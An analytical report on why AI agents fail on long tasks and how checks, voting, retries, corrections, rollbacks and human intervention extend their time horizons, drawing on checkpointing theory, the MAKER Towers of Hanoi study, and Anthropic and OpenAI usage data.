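Here *μ* is the mean time between failures and *C* is the time the program takes to save its state. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) describes a machine with 100,000 components, each of which fails once a century on average, so some component fails about every 8.8 hours. If a save takes ten minutes, the program should save roughly every 100 minutes.

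A crash is obvious at once, whereas an agent that has misread a date carries on working. The closer comparison is with what engineers call a silent error, as when cosmic radiation flips a bit in memory and the simulation continues with a wrong number. The program then has to verify its state before each save, which takes an additional time *V*. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2016), in *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors*, give the rule for this case:

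$$t \approx \sqrt{\mu(V + C)}$$

The factor of 2 disappears because silent errors are detected later than crashes. A crash stops the program immediately, on average halfway through an interval, so it wastes half an interval's work. A silent error wastes the whole interval because it goes unnoticed until the verification at the end.

This is the agent formula for cheap checks in different symbols. The mean time between an agent's fatal errors is 1/*L*, and the cost of a check, measured in hours of agent work, is *c*/*w*. So an agent that stops and reports when something goes wrong can go about 40% longer between checks than one that makes errors equally often but keeps working.

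Engineers have also studied how to handle unreliable verification. In *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) write that perfect detectors are very difficult, perhaps impossible, to design. They consider errors that are invisible at first and become easier to detect as they spread through the calculation. A program may therefore pass verification and save a state that is already corrupt. Their simplest remedy is to keep two saved states and trust the newer one only after the next verification also succeeds. If that verification fails, the program returns to the older state, which is known to be sound.

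The programmer could do the same with the billing records. The misread dates might look fine in a list of customers and become obvious only when the agent produces the monthly bills. By then the programmer has accepted the customer list and needs a copy of the work from before that check. This remedy works only if every error shows up within a known time. If an error may stay hidden until the first customer complains, both copies might already contain it.

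Quick checks that miss some errors can still be useful between thorough ones. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues analyse programs that run quick tests during each interval and a check at the end that is guaranteed to find any error. They rank a quick test by dividing *r*/(2 − *r*) by the time it takes, where *r* is the share of errors it finds. A test that finds half the errors therefore ranks above one that finds 90% if it takes less than about 41% as long. Quick tests that raise false alarms were of little use, because each alarm sends the program back to its last save. An agent could likewise run quick automatic tests every few minutes and leave the careful reading to a person every couple of hours, provided the tests rarely fail on correct work.

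### A million steps with votes instead of people

Engineers can also catch errors without a detector. The program reruns each segment from the last save until two results agree. This assumes that two errors will almost never produce the same wrong answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using a system called MAKER.

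The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and every one had to be correct. Leading models of mid-2025 could reliably solve the puzzle only with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves.

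MAKER gives each move to a fresh copy of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The copy receives the strategy to follow, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, since both tend to be signs of confusion. It keeps asking new copies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and passes that answer on. MAKER solved the puzzle without error.

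The arithmetic shows why so few votes were enough. If each reply is right with probability *p*, and the wrong replies all agree with one another, which is the worst case, then the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of *k* with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is wrong. With a single reply per move, the system would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes gives it a 35% chance of finishing without an error, and a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. Each extra vote cuts the error rate per move by a factor of about 1,000, so the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. A perfect check would need even fewer replies, since the system could stop at the first correct one.

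This depends on keeping the pieces small. If each copy had to produce many moves at a time, two copies would agree only if both got the entire sequence right, and the cost would rise exponentially with the length of the sequence. At one error per 1,000 moves, giving each copy 1,000 moves would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and giving it 10,000 would multiply it by about 22,000. The reviewer who sees only the finished billing job faces the same problem.

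Votes also have to be independent, and here they mostly were. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, nearly all the moves were settled within a few votes, but one took 18 rounds for no apparent reason. The researchers also looked at what would have happened if they hadn't discarded long and badly formatted replies. The first two votes would both have been wrong on more moves than chance would explain.

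MAKER is strong evidence that errors need not accumulate over a long task, even with a weak model, but much weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because the puzzle meets conditions that most work doesn't. The model only had to carry out a strategy the researchers supplied. They knew in advance what counted as one step, and a few lines of text described everything a copy of the model needed to know. Each position also had exactly one correct next move, so a program could check whether two replies agreed. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems people or agents can break down in this way. They report promising early results with a version that divides up large multiplications by itself, but a multiplication also has a single right answer.

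In the billing job, somebody first has to work out the steps. Two correct programs for converting currencies may have almost no lines in common, so counting identical answers would not work, and another model or a person would have to judge whether the programs do the same thing. And for some steps, the most common answer is wrong. If the customers are European, the date 03/04/2026 in the old database means April 3, but most copies of an agent might read it as March 4, and a vote would then select the wrong date.

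## When trying again does not help

A retry can repeat the original mistake, just as a vote among copies of an agent picks the wrong date when most of them misread it in the same way. In the simplest model, the agent has a 50% chance of getting a two-hour piece right on every attempt, however often it has already failed, so three attempts would give at least one correct version 87.5% of the time. Real agents do worse because they fail at some pieces every time and because an error can stay in the conversation or the files after someone has noticed it.

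### Tasks that fail every time

On METR's tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of passing each mixed task is 50%, a single attempt succeeds half the time on average across all the tasks. Allowing three attempts raises that only to 62.5%, because the agent passes 87.5% of the mixed third in addition to the third it always passes. More attempts can't raise the rate above about 67%, since the agent always fails the remaining third.

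Even the first retry is unlikely to succeed. After one failure, the task can't be one that always succeeds, and it is twice as likely to be one that always fails as to be a mixed one. The second attempt therefore has a 1 in 6 chance of success. If it fails, the third has a 1 in 10 chance, and if that fails too, the fourth has a 1 in 18 chance.

Suppose each of the eight pieces of the billing job falls into one of these three groups at random. The chance that the agent can do all eight is two-thirds to the eighth power, or 4%. So even if a programmer caught every error and allowed unlimited retries, the agent would finish the job only 4% of the time, whereas it would finish every time if its attempts were independent. If impossible pieces tend to occur in the same jobs, the chance of finishing is higher, but at most 67%.

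Newer agents also gain less from repeated tries than they would if the tries were independent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet tried each of 87 tasks five times and passed 19.3% of the runs. If the runs had been independent, about 57 of the tasks would have passed at least once. Only 24 did, and 12 of those passed every time. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives seven sets of results on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. In these, three tries solved 9 to 14 percentage points more tasks than one try, while independent tries would have added 28 to 38 points.

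Retrying sometimes helps more. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1 attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, so with enough retries it could have passed all but one. The researchers had chosen a mid-range model whose results they expected to vary on these scenarios.

Another attempt can help if a run was unlucky, but not if the task is too hard for the agent, so a reviewer who sees a run going badly needs to know which is the case. Automatic warnings may not distinguish the two. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that researchers often test failure predictors on runs from many tasks at once, so a predictor could score well just by recognising hard tasks.

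New information can help where retrying does not, because it changes what the agent is likely to do, whereas a retry only samples the same behaviour again. An agent may misread the dates on every attempt until the programmer mentions that the customers are European, and then nearly always get that piece right. But information does not help with a piece that the agent lacks the skill to do.

An agent can also learn from its own failures. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tests a method in which the agent works out how to repair a mistake and keeps the lesson for later. Agents made three attempts at each of 185 tasks they had previously failed, with up to two full runs per attempt. They succeeded on all three attempts for 9.7% of the tasks with plain retrying and 18.9% with the lessons. Even with the lessons, they failed at least one attempt on about four in five tasks.

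*The Horizon Gap* reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they correct it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which such self-correction is especially bad at fixing. If this is right, plain retries will fix a smaller share of the remaining failures as models improve.

### Do agents get safer as they go on?

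The constant-hazard model also assumes that the risk of a fatal error stays the same throughout a task. Gus Hamilton tested this by refitting METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to study how long patients or machine parts survive. In terms of the 50% horizon *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1, as it does for parts that wear out. At a *k* of 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into the task.

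Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord notes that the agents' values cluster around 0.6 and changed little as models improved, while the human value is about 0.37. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rates were lower throughout a task, not because those rates fell more steeply.

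The table shows what this means for an agent with a two-hour horizon. The human column is for a person with the same horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Weibull, *k* = 0.37 (human) | Mix of easy and hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% | 24% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% | 9% |

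Under the Weibull model, the agent would finish the 16-hour billing job alone about 9% of the time, more than 20 times the constant-hazard figure. It would also fail more of the short pieces. These numbers are sensitive to the model's shape parameter, *k*. If *k* were 0.9, the chance of finishing the billing job would be only 1%. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and their estimates differ greatly at the extremes. Ord's example is the 99% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, which is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic curve.

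A falling hazard rate seems to be an argument against fresh starts. An agent that has worked on the billing records for 14 hours may know the database well and have made most of the difficult choices. With *k* at 0.6, an agent has a 50% chance of getting through the first two hours and, if it reaches the last two, an 83% chance of getting through them. If a new agent took over for every two-hour piece, each would have a 50% chance of getting through its piece. Without checks, the chance of finishing the whole job would fall from 9% to 0.4%, and with half-hour pieces it would fall to 0.006%.

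Starting a new agent for every piece could make frequent checks harmful. Suppose the programmer misses 10% of faulty pieces. With a constant hazard rate, checking every hour instead of every four hours lengthens the pair's horizon from 10.6 hours to 17.1. With *k* at 0.6 and a new agent for every piece, the same change shortens the horizon from 16.3 hours to 12.3. On this view, the programmer should still check often but let the same agent continue after each accepted piece.

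The weakness of this argument is that METR's data show whether an agent completed each task, not when it made its fatal error. The fit compares short tasks with different, longer ones, so it doesn't track how the risk changes during a single task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. The last column of the table assumes that the agent has a constant half-life of six hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. The results are close to the Weibull's with *k* at 0.6, although the agent's hazard rate stays constant within each task. The average hazard rate falls only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from easy tasks.

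If this explanation is right, a fresh start loses no progress, but a retry is less likely to succeed. An agent that has just failed a two-hour piece from this mixture has a 24% chance of succeeding on its next attempt, instead of 50%. Falling hazard rates and repeated failures would then have the same cause.

GPT-5's results show that tasks vary in difficulty, and in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, 78% of the variation in Sonnet's scores was between tasks, not between runs of the same task. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025) found groups of tasks in METR's data on which results departed from the fitted curve together. The pattern remained in a more detailed model that treated each task as a series of steps. This evidence does not rule out that agents also become less likely to fail as they work. A direct test would compare how often the original agent and a new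 one complete a half-finished job that is known to be sound.

### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

In one experiment, accuracy fell within a run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

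To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors, so the length of the conversation was not the problem. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

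Making models larger did not help, but letting them reason before answering did. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. In models that did not reason, removing the earlier turns reduced the effect, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve it. Most agents now reason before they act, so the effect may matter less than it did. The scoring was also unusually lenient, because an addition could count as correct even if the total it started from was wrong, whereas in the billing job a correct calculation on misread dates still gives a wrong bill.

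Models also did worse when they received instructions in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems into small pieces of information. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In a problem about making snowballs, for example, the user first asked when they would be ready, and only later said how fast they were made and how fast they melted. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

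Most of the loss was in consistency. Across ten conversations about the same task, a model's good results fell by only 16%, but the gap between its good and bad results grew by 112%. The models tended to guess at missing details, attempt a full answer too early, and then keep that answer as new facts arrived. When the researchers gave all the pieces in one message, scores were 95% of those for the original instruction, so splitting the instruction lost little of its content.

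Laban and Hayashi's simulated user supplied missing facts but never pointed out a mistake, so their study did not test how well models respond to corrections. They found no loss in performance on translation, where new sentences did not change the translation of earlier ones. The risk is greatest when a late fact requires the agent to change work it has already done.

Tests from 2026 still show losses. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the loss depended on the model and the task, and models that did better on complete instructions did not necessarily lose less. In question answering without access to documents, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found an average relative loss of 17% across ten models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method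 that recovered 75–100% of the loss in open models.

Li and colleagues also tested how much the models' own earlier replies lowered their scores. Replacing all of them with the word "Acknowledged" raised scores by only 2.7 points on average. The researchers then took 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. With about six replacements to try in each conversation, some of those improvements were probably luck. Still, most replacements changed nothing, which suggests that the damage often comes from one or two bad replies and that a programmer who can find them can keep the rest of the conversation.

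### Where errors enter

Finding the source of an error is hard because it usually lies well before the first visible symptom. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. Human annotators had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 of these runs. In 37 of those 88, Claude placed the origin earlier than the humans had, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

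This early start does not show that an agent's risk of a fatal error falls later in a task. An agent with a constant hazard rate would have the same median among its failed runs if its tasks were between five and six half-lives long, because few of its runs would get far before the first fatal error.

The most common faults were wrong decisions despite adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%). In 34 runs the agents responded to a problem, usually with a new plan or a retry. None of these responses fully removed the faulty information, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in long tasks, where agents fix individual results instead of checking the assumptions behind them.

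Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which safeguards would have addressed each fault. A separate reviewer model that read the evidence the agents had ignored would have addressed 74% of them. Fixing the goal and its limits at the start would have addressed 67%, checking beliefs against the actual files or web pages 43%, and requiring a source for every stored fact 38%. Human review would have addressed only about a third. A person who read as much as the reviewer model might do better, but few people will read an agent's whole record. These figures are Claude's judgments about old records, and nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place.

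*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, suggests that inherited errors are still a problem for newer models. Of GPT-5.4's failures, 52% involved losing track of earlier information, using the wrong saved state, or building on an earlier wrong result. Across the models tested, building on an earlier wrong result was the most common of the three.

### Correct, roll back or start again

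After finding the misread dates, the programmer can correct the agent in the same conversation, return the agent and its files to a point before the error, or give a new agent a summary of the job so far.

Correcting in place takes the least effort and keeps all the sound work. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using a benchmark in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. They stopped agents at 319 points where one had entered a wrong value, and had gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 take over. The new agent got 66% of the next few entries right when it received a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when it received an uninformative note of the same length.

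A correction has to contain the answer, or at least point towards it. A note that identified the wrong entry without giving the right value had no clear effect. A note that also gave the right value helped, but mostly with the entry it named. So if a programmer writes "The dates are day first", the agent may correct the dates but leave the monthly totals it calculated from the old ones.

Corrections can also break work that was already right. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 coding tasks whose requirements changed over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40–73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. So after each correction, the programmer should also rerun the checks on earlier pieces.

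Rolling back removes the error from both the files and the conversation, but this would have been enough in only about a third of the runs Wang and colleagues studied, because an agent with a faulty plan or faulty instructions will make the same error again. A rollback also erases whatever the agent learned from the failure, so the programmer has to tell it again. And because symptoms appear late, a rollback can discard a lot of work. If the agent misread the dates in hour 3 and the programmer notices in hour 12, returning to hour 3 discards nine hours of work, including parts that had nothing to do with dates.

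Starting again with a summary keeps the files but drops the old conversation. Laban and Hayashi recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then taking the result to a new conversation. Staying in the old conversation can hurt performance, even if the user repeats all the facts. In their results, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored an average of 59% when the facts arrived one at a time. Repeating them all at the end of the same conversation raised the score to 77%, but giving them together in a new conversation raised it to 91%.

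The summary must describe the database as it is. When Pakhomov and colleagues left the agent's mistake visible in the history, 50% of entries were correct. When they rewrote the history to show that the agent had entered the right value, while the grid still contained the wrong one, the share fell to 44%. If the old agent writes the summary, it may also pass on the misreading as a fact. So the programmer should compare the summary with the database and list any records that still need fixing.

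No experiment has compared correcting in place, starting again and rolling back on the same long jobs. The evidence favours correcting in place when the error is local and the programmer knows the answer, and starting again when the plan or the conversation has gone wrong. Rolling back is best when the damage has spread through the files and an undamaged copy exists, provided the agent also gets the information it lacked the first time.

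### Actions that cannot be undone

A rollback can restore a database, but it can't unsend a bill, and it may cause the agent to send the bill again. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which agents repeated payments after a rollback, because it had returned them to a point before the payment without reversing the payment at the bank. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching an identifier to each request, so the bank ignores a repeat. But an agent writes its request afresh each time, and the new version may not match the old identifier.

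An incorrect status message can cause the same damage. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after they had changed a database in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agent that took over saw a message, either true or false, reporting that the change had succeeded or failed. When the change had added a record, claude-sonnet-5 added it again in 51% of runs if the message wrongly reported failure, and in about 4% if it correctly reported success. The false message stated that no data had changed, so retrying was reasonable. The agent or the programmer should check the database itself before retrying after a reported failure.

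There is little evidence on irreversible damage in real work. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents did nothing that affected a shared or outside system. Rollback would probably suffice less often in jobs where agents send messages or move money.

When an action can't be undone, the check has to come first. The agent can prepare the bills as drafts and work on a copy of the database, so that everything it does before the programmer's approval is reversible. The remaining limit is how often the programmer misses a faulty batch. If half the draft batches are faulty and the programmer misses 10% of those, one in 11 approved batches will still be wrong. The firm can send corrections and refunds, but the customers will already have received the wrong bills.

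## Conversations against single requests: the 19-hour and 3.5-hour estimates

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the best-known estimate of how much people extend the length of tasks an AI can finish, based on ordinary use of Claude. It estimates that Claude succeeds half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours when it gets a single request, and would do so on tasks of about 19 hours when it works in a conversation. METR's benchmark puts the length at about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the data. If people's corrections explain the whole gap between 3.5 and 19 hours, they make the tasks Claude can finish half the time more than five times as long.

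### How Anthropic arrived at the figures

Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Both came from one week in November 2025. A conversation could include many turns, but each API record held only one request and one response because the data didn't link requests to earlier ones.

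Claude then answered questions about each transcript, including how long the task would take a skilled person alone and whether Claude had completed it. Anthropic matched the transcripts to O*NET, a US government catalogue of work tasks such as "modifying software to correct errors". For each catalogue task with at least 100 transcripts, Anthropic calculated a typical length and a success rate. It then fitted a straight line to the results for each service.

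On the API, success fell from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the trend line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly. The 19-hour estimate is an extrapolation that assumes the Claude.ai trend line stays straight until it crosses 50%. Anthropic mentions this in the full report but not in a shorter summary (Anthropic, 2026), which gives the figure as "around 19 hours."

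The API figure isn't an unassisted horizon in METR's sense, because Claude gives only one response instead of working through many steps. Some records also came from the middle of a longer exchange, so a person may already have corrected the work.

### The case for conversation

Anthropic suggests that a conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets the user correct course after each one. In a conversation, the programmer could point out the misread dates, which a single request doesn't allow.

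In the simple model of checks and retries, an agent with a 3.5-hour horizon could reach 19 hours if the user checked often and caught at least 82% of its fatal errors.

The gap between the two services also grows with task length, as expected if corrections matter more when more can go wrong. Claude.ai tasks would take a person 3.1 hours on average, and Claude succeeded on 67% of them. A straight line from that point to 50% at 19 hours falls by about 1.1 percentage points per hour, from about 70% for the shortest tasks to 65% at five hours. Over that range, Claude.ai's lead over the API grows from about 10 points to about 20.

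But the same line implies that Claude failed at about 30% of even the shortest tasks, with a user there to correct it. If failures came mainly from errors building up over a task, Claude would succeed at nearly all very short tasks. Much of the failure in these data must have other causes, such as requests Claude could not fulfil however short the task.

The API estimate of 3.5 hours also exceeds METR's 2 hours, although a single response gives Claude fewer chances to fix its mistakes. Human help probably explains little of that difference, so something else, such as easier tasks or more lenient scoring, can evidently raise a horizon by that much.

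### Who brings which tasks

METR gives every model the same tasks, but Anthropic's users choose which tasks to bring. Suppose Claude could complete half of all ten-hour tasks without help. If users bring it 80% of the tasks it would complete and 40% of those it would fail, it succeeds on two-thirds of the tasks it receives, a 17-point increase without any human correction. If users are choosier about long tasks, because these take more effort to explain and waste more time when they fail, this selection also flattens the line.

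Anthropic acknowledges this selection problem and expects it on both services. API customers pick tasks that suit automation, while Claude.ai users pick tasks that benefit from going back and forth. Some of this selection works against Claude.ai, because its users are also more likely to bring tasks they couldn't do alone.

The two services also handle different kinds of work. Computing and mathematics make up about half of API records but about a third of Claude.ai conversations, while education makes up 4% of API records and 16% of Claude.ai conversations. On Claude.ai, Claude succeeded at 78% of requests for help with everyday life, which averaged 1.8 hours, and 61% of software requests, which averaged 3.3 hours. The difference in length would account for less than two points of that 17-point gap. The Claude.ai line implies a drop of the same size, 17 points, between a three-hour task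 and a 19-hour one.

Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A different mix of tasks could therefore produce the gap between 3.5 and 19 hours, even if conversation had no effect.

### Claude as timekeeper and judge

Anthropic checked Claude's judgments of success against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, but for the API it relied on internal and synthetic data. It considers the measures right in direction but not exact. Because the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, a small bias in these judgments can change the estimates a lot. If Claude counted five percentage points too many successes on both services, the correct estimates would be about 14 hours and two hours instead of 19 and 3.5.

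Abandoned work is one likely source of such a bias. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), GPT-5 judged 5,305 transcripts of METR's staff working with Claude Code. It tended to count a task as a success if the user left without complaining. It also judged each transcript separately, so it missed when someone retried a failed task in a new session. If Claude judges the same way, it will count the task as a success when a programmer gives up, closes the chat and fixes the dates by hand.

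An API record contains no later reaction from the user, such as a complaint or thanks. Claude has to judge the response without that evidence, so its mistakes may differ from those it makes on conversations, and nobody knows which service they make look better.

The task lengths are also rough estimates. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Sonnet 4.5, given only each task's title and description, ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers had, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with their 0.50. But it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. This compresses the range of lengths and makes success seem to fall faster with length than it really does, which would make the 19-hour estimate too low.

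An error in the opposite direction is also possible, because Claude estimates a task's length from the same transcript it uses to judge success. A conversation that breaks down early may look like a shorter task than one that ends with a finished program. Too many failures would then be counted as short tasks, which would make the line too flat.

### Why the 19 hours is unstable

Even if every judgment were right, a line this shallow would give a poor estimate of where it crosses 50%. Suppose the Claude.ai line passes through the service's overall average of 67% at 3.1 hours. The crossing then depends on how often Claude succeeds at slightly longer tasks:

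| Success on five-hour tasks | Fall per extra hour | Line crosses 50% at |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.5 points | 35 hours |
| 65% | 1.1 points | 19 hours |
| 64% | 1.6 points | 14 hours |
| 63% | 2.1 points | 11 hours |

If the success rate at five hours were one percentage point higher, the 19-hour estimate would rise by 16 hours, and if it were one point lower, the estimate would fall by about five. The API line falls about three times as fast and crosses 50% within the range of the data, so the same change moves the 3.5-hour estimate by only about ten minutes.

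The API estimate has a different weakness. Across all API records, the success rate was 49% and the average task length was 1.7 hours, but the fitted line gives a success rate of about 56% at that length. The most likely reason is that the fit gives rare kinds of task as much weight as common ones. A line with the same slope through the overall average would cross 50% at about 1.4 hours instead of 3.5.

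Grouping transcripts by type of task can also hide how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, because one type can include both correcting a line of code and rebuilding a whole program. Suppose half of debugging jobs take one hour and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half take three hours and succeed 50% of the time. The average is 70% at two hours. Suppose also that half of course-planning jobs take four hours and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half take eight hours and succeed 46% of the time. The average is 68% at six hours. A line through the two averages reaches 50% at 42 hours, even though success falls to 50% at three hours for debugging and at less than eight for course planning.

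Anthropic gives no margin of error for either estimate. Nguyen and Fithian say that estimating a horizon requires, among other things, confidence intervals and a way to tell whether the estimate has performed well. Even METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as quoted in *How to game the METR plot*.

### What later reports add

Anthropic said in January that it would keep tracking the measure, but the main text of its March and June reports gives no new estimate. A new estimate might not show progress even if models improve. Anthropic points out that people may give a better model harder versions of the same tasks, which would hold the success rate down.

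In the March report, Anthropic (2026) used a week of data from February 2026 to examine whether practice helps. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow type of task, and about 4 after Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, study or personal reasons. The longer-standing users also went back and forth with Claude more and handed over whole tasks less.

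This modestly supports the idea that people's steering matters, since they should get better at it with practice. But people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, and those who joined early may have already been more technical. Experienced users may also be better at judging which tasks are worth bringing to Claude, rather than at correcting it.

The January comparison has also become harder to repeat, because by February Claude Code made up a large share of the API sample. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small requests, and Anthropic's method labels each as a separate task. A new API line would partly measure fragments of longer jobs, some of which a person was supervising.

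Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) offers a closer comparison because it covers similar requests for blog posts and articles in different products. The median conversation that produced a post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, another Anthropic product, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. However, Anthropic did not report which posts turned out better, and Claude Code sessions used Opus, its more capable class of model, far more often.

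### The same tasks, assigned at random

To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to draw tasks from one pool and randomly assign each to a single request or a conversation. They could ask people to submit tasks they were about to bring to Claude, along with their opening request, and make the assignment afterward. The tasks would still come from real use, but people's judgment about what Claude can do would affect both groups equally.

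Both groups would need the same model and tools. Results should be scored by someone who doesn't know which group they came from, and an abandoned task should count as a failure. Skilled people would have to do at least some of the tasks alone to establish how long they take, and the range of task lengths would have to extend past 20 hours to avoid extrapolation. The users should also record their time.

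A third group would separate the effect of people's corrections from the effect of the extra work Claude does in a conversation. By Claude's estimate, people spent 15 minutes on a task with Claude in the chat service and 5 minutes through the API. In the third group, a program would answer each of Claude's responses with a fixed message, such as a request to check the work and continue. If Claude did as well with these messages as with a person's replies, the benefit would come from the additional attempts rather than from the corrections.

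If success on five-hour tasks really is 65% in conversation and 45% without it, just under 100 tasks in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding the task length at which success in conversation drops to 50% would take many more tasks, a good share of them at least as long as the billing job.

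## How often people step in when agents do real work

Researchers can measure how often people correct agents by using logs of agents at work, which contain people's messages and interruptions. The comparison between 3.5 and 19 hours doesn't include this information for the Claude conversations it covers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published analyses of work logs from their staff and customers, and Stanford researchers have collected others from volunteers. To measure the gain from help, we would want three numbers for each range of task lengths: the share of tasks that agents finished alone, the share they finished with help, and the share that failed.

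### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people intervened in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The finding covers six months of work in its research organisation, which includes managers and people who build infrastructure. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably also the ones where a person would find it hardest to spot a mistake.

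The figure covers only successes, so the gain from human help could be large or zero. If the agent would have failed every task in which someone intervened, people more than doubled its successes. But if it would have finished all of those tasks anyway, people did not raise the success rate, though they may have got results they liked better.

In its November report on where agents' performance remains uneven, OpenAI measured how often they succeeded without intervention. According to EconoTimes, their unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's logistic curve to each month's two figures gives an unassisted horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October.

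Combining OpenAI's two reports gives a rough estimate of the share of tasks that succeeded with help, which neither EconoTimes nor The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) includes. In March, 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks succeeded unaided. If exactly half of the successful tasks of that length involved an intervention, another 13% succeeded with help, for a total of 26%. If the agent would also have failed all the assisted tasks on its own, people extended its horizon from about 50 minutes to about two hours.

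The gain would be smaller if the agent would have finished some of the assisted tasks anyway, and larger if people helped with well over half of the successes. The calculation also mixes two methods, because OpenAI updated its method for the November figures. In addition, the September figure pools six months. The calculation therefore shows only that a gain of more than double is possible.

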